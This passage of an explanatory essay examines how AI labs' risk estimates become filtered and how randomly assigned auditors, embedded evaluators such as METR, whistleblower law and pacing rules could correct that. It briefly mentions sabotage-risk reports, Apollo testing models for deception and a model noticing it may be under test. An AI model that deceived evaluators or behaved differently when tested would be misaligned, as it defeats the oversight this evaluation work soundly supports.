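A published risk rating usually gives one view, even if the people behind it disagreed. Suppose two labs each ask 20 specialists to assess a model. In the first lab, all 20 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. In the second, 17 put it at 1% and three at 30%, an average of about 5%. If both labs report the typical view, they will publish the same low rating, even though three people in the second lab believe the company is about to do something extremely dangerous.

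Anthropic has shown that a lab can also publish reviews of its risk reports. In 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk, alongside an internal review and an external review by METR. The August 2026 report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is hardly an independent critic.

Even a full record of the comments would miss people who had already left or who kept quiet because they thought objecting was pointless. If the three worried specialists in the second lab left or kept quiet, that lab's next report could show complete agreement.

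## What could correct the selection?

A lab can ask outsiders to check its risk estimates. But if the lab chooses them, it may pick people as optimistic as its staff, or people who keep quiet about their worries so that it will hire them again. Regulators have faced the same problem with pollution, vehicle emissions and credit ratings, and researchers have measured how much it matters who picks the checker.

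### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator could ban auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but regulators, auditors and factories all still considered the reports unreliable.

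Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 233 entered the new system, according to 3ie, a funder of the research. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
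- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of measuring and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report this falsely. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Honest reports exposed those plants to the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for large violations.

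Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the plants that had not hired them. The reform therefore corrected filtered reporting without replacing the auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

### When leniency wins customers

Having more auditors can make the problem worse if the customer still chooses between them. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more of the vehicles they tested, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers preferred lenient inspectors, although the leniency was illegal and exposed other people to pollution.

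Credit ratings seem to have followed the same pattern. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch grew most, the two older agencies' ratings became higher and less informative. When competition from Fitch was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when competition was high.

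Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere. This counts against the explanation that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits agencies could expect from a good reputation, so they had less reason to protect it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, set out the opposing view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

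The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the older agencies rated governments more favourably after Fitch gained market share, but less favourably after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

If a lab could choose among evaluators' risk estimates, the one it published could be misleading even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose the true risk of releasing a model is 10%, and three evaluators make independent errors of the size assumed for the five labs earlier. If the lab publishes only the lowest estimate, it will typically be about 4.6%. Assigning an evaluator at random would remove this bias, even if the evaluators were no more careful.

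### Who evaluates the AI labs

Anthropic chose METR, the non-profit that Benton joined, and now gives six of its staff much the same access as employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists independence as a requirement, so evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

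METR's review of automated research at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but conceded in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR exposed this filtered reporting by making the difference public. But when a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's own report, Anthropic declined to supply the missing information. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted in the company's reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

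OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the assessors good choices but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. That access matters because tests of a finished model can miss what happens during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

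The British government runs and funds the UK AI Security Institute, so no lab can replace it with a more lenient evaluator. It has published findings that a lab might not welcome, such as how often Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. But it isn't a regulator, and it can test unreleased models only because the labs agree to share them.

Commercial evaluators may become more common. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, although Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has more reason than a charity to stay on good terms with AI developers.

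Critics have made opposing complaints about evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics consider some evaluators too close to effective altruism. Those critics could suspect METR of selecting for high risk estimates. Choosing evaluators at random from a qualified pool would partly answer both complaints, if the pool included people with different views.

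Gujarat's technicians could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but no comparable instrument exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure this risk and that companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims about it, so she thinks talk of auditing is premature. If she is right, publishing the evidence so that many people can judge it may be more useful for now than relying on a few evaluators' conclusions.

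### Different remedies for different problems

Better evaluators mainly correct filtered reporting. They would do less about a lab whose staff are sincerely too optimistic, or whose leaders know the danger and go ahead anyway. The table shows which problem each of the other remedies would mainly address.

| Remedy | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Filtered reporting, and selection through dismissals |
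| Forecasts from the record of similar projects | Optimistic estimates, whether from selection or motivated reasoning |
| Scored forecasts | Selection in promotion |
| Anonymous polls | Filtered reporting |
| A veto for the most cautious assessor | The effect of selection on decisions |
| Ownership that limits investors' power | Selection of leaders |
| Rules that apply to every lab | The knowing gamble |

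### Protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower laws make it harder for a company to punish staff who report a danger. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports.

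The law doesn't protect engineers whose work has nothing to do with safety, or disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI was about contact with such an evaluator. Someone who thinks the next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but hasn't seen anything in particular, may also find it hard to show a "specific" danger.

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules require an employer to justify dismissing a whistleblower, and they protect disclosures to the press in some circumstances. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled.

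Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that 82% of employees who came forward by name reported having been fired, forced out or moved to different duties. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. A reward like that is harder to design for AI, because a warning that prevents a catastrophe recovers no money.

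### Forecasts from the record of similar projects

Planners can correct an optimistic forecast by looking at how similar projects turned out and adjusting the forecast to match. They don't need to decide whether the forecasters were biased or dishonest. The British government adopted this method for transport projects after research by Flyvbjerg and others. Under guidance from 2004, planners who wanted no more than a 20% chance of an overrun were to add 57% to the estimated cost of a rail project.

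The method improved the forecast for Edinburgh's trams, but not by enough. The promoters expected to spend about £320 million, and the adjusted forecast gave a 20% chance of spending more than £400 million. The trams cost £776 million.

Labs have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but they do have records of smaller failures. If a lab found a serious fault after release in four of its last twenty models, a team that puts the chance of one in the next model at 2% should have to explain why its estimate is so much lower. Louis Ullian's record of past rocket failures gave NASA a similar check, and the failure rate it implied was far closer to the truth than management's estimate.

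People can disagree about which cases are similar to a catastrophic risk, as the sceptics and the concerned experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. A lab that can choose its own comparison may therefore choose one that suits it.

### Scored forecasts and anonymous polls

A lab could ask its specialists for dozens of forecasts a year, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test or whether attackers will break a safeguard within a month. Suppose someone gives 40 possible problems a 5% chance each, and eight of them occur. If the estimates were right and the problems were independent, the chance of eight or more occurring would be less than one in a thousand, so the lab would learn within a year that this person was too optimistic. At Moody's, a good accuracy record seems to have protected analysts who were somewhat pessimistic, and scoring forecasts could do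 the same for worried people at a lab.

Companies have tried something similar. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, where staff bet on questions about the business. The markets predicted better than the companies' experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. Google's markets were too optimistic, but the errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

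The main objection is that people who score well on short-term forecasts may not be better at judging the risk of rare disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Scores would therefore show who is careless about the near future, but not who is right about extinction.

An anonymous poll could show managers what people are unwilling to tell them. In the earlier example of a lab of 100 people, a poll answered honestly would give the true average of 10%, not the 7.2% that management hears when ten worried staff hold back. But if those ten had left and been replaced by people who believed 2%, the poll would also give 7.2%, and the result wouldn't show that anyone had left. A lab could partly solve this by also polling former staff.

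A poll of employees' risk estimates is hard to keep anonymous in a team of eight where everyone knows who is worried. Outside evaluators could run the poll and publish only the spread of answers across the company. The company's lawyers might still advise against it, because a victim's lawyer could use a high average as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### A veto for the most cautious assessor

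In the earlier example of five labs, giving each lab a veto almost always blocked a release with a 10% risk, but also blocked an acceptable one 61% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to five assessors inside one lab. A compromise is to require two objections to block a release, in which case the dangerous one goes ahead about 1% of the time and the acceptable one 79% of the time. This gives up little safety and prevents one unusually worried assessor from blocking a release alone.

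Both figures assume that the assessors make independent errors and that nobody chose them for their views. If management knows the views of ten candidates and appoints the five least worried, the chance of the dangerous release rises from about 0.06% to 5.5%, even if each of the five has a veto. A veto also gives a company a stronger reason to replace whoever holds it, as HBOS and Lehman replaced their risk officers. SUBSAFE avoids this by keeping the technical authority separate from the managers who want the submarine to sail.

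### Trustees and founders

Investors can remove a worried chief executive who gives up too much revenue. Anthropic's ownership structure makes this harder. Fortune described the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

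This structure protects the founders' risk estimates from pressure by investors, but also from correction by anyone who thinks they are too low. If founders tend to overestimate how safe AI would be in their own hands, as in the earlier example, the structure preserves that error. The founders lose control if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's powers have no such limit, although Anthropic can amend them.

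Formal authority may not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but staff and investors reversed its decision within five days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet faced a similar conflict.

### Can labs push each other to be careful?

Amodei argues that a careful company can improve the others, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This would make competition for staff favour caution. However, the evidence is Amodei's own experience, and a rival could adopt a visible practice without becoming more worried about risk.

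Amodei does not think this is enough. As Stanton reports, he warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however careful most of the others were, a problem much like the unilateralist's curse. On 30 November 2026 he proposed five principles for federal legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
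2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee at every frontier lab.
4. A waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, would apply before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
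5. The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed training its next model from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if it applied throughout, and the training delay would put off dangerous abilities by two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the proposals would gain months, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take years.

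Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Investors do not seem to have expected much sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), though possibly for other reasons.

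### The October bill and regulatory capture

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker than the November proposals. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web summarised the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The November proposals ask for licensed evaluators and let the government act through an administrative process. Under the bill, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

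David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Amodei of regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to suit one's own company. He criticized the October bill for covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The burden could be much heavier for smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million.

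The charge is weaker against the waiting period, because it would mainly burden the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A proposal can also be sincere even if it helps its author. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has faced this accusation for years. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Noah's position seems the better answer to regulatory capture, because people can judge a rule's effect on safety and on small rivals without knowing its author's motives.

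Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

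### Slowing down alone or together

Sacks has also argued that labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is true of any single lab, and Anthropic has slowed down to a small extent. But in Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. A worried lab that is knowingly gambling needs some assurance that the others will slow down too.

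Labs that give each other that assurance may be breaking the law. Benton notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves could be liable under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

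The subscribers would have to show an agreement, and executives can publicly support the same policy without making one. Even an unsuccessful suit could make leaders more guarded in discussing the danger, which would add to filtered reporting. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

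Their caution is understandable, since an exemption for safety could also cover an agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law that set the pace for every lab would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.
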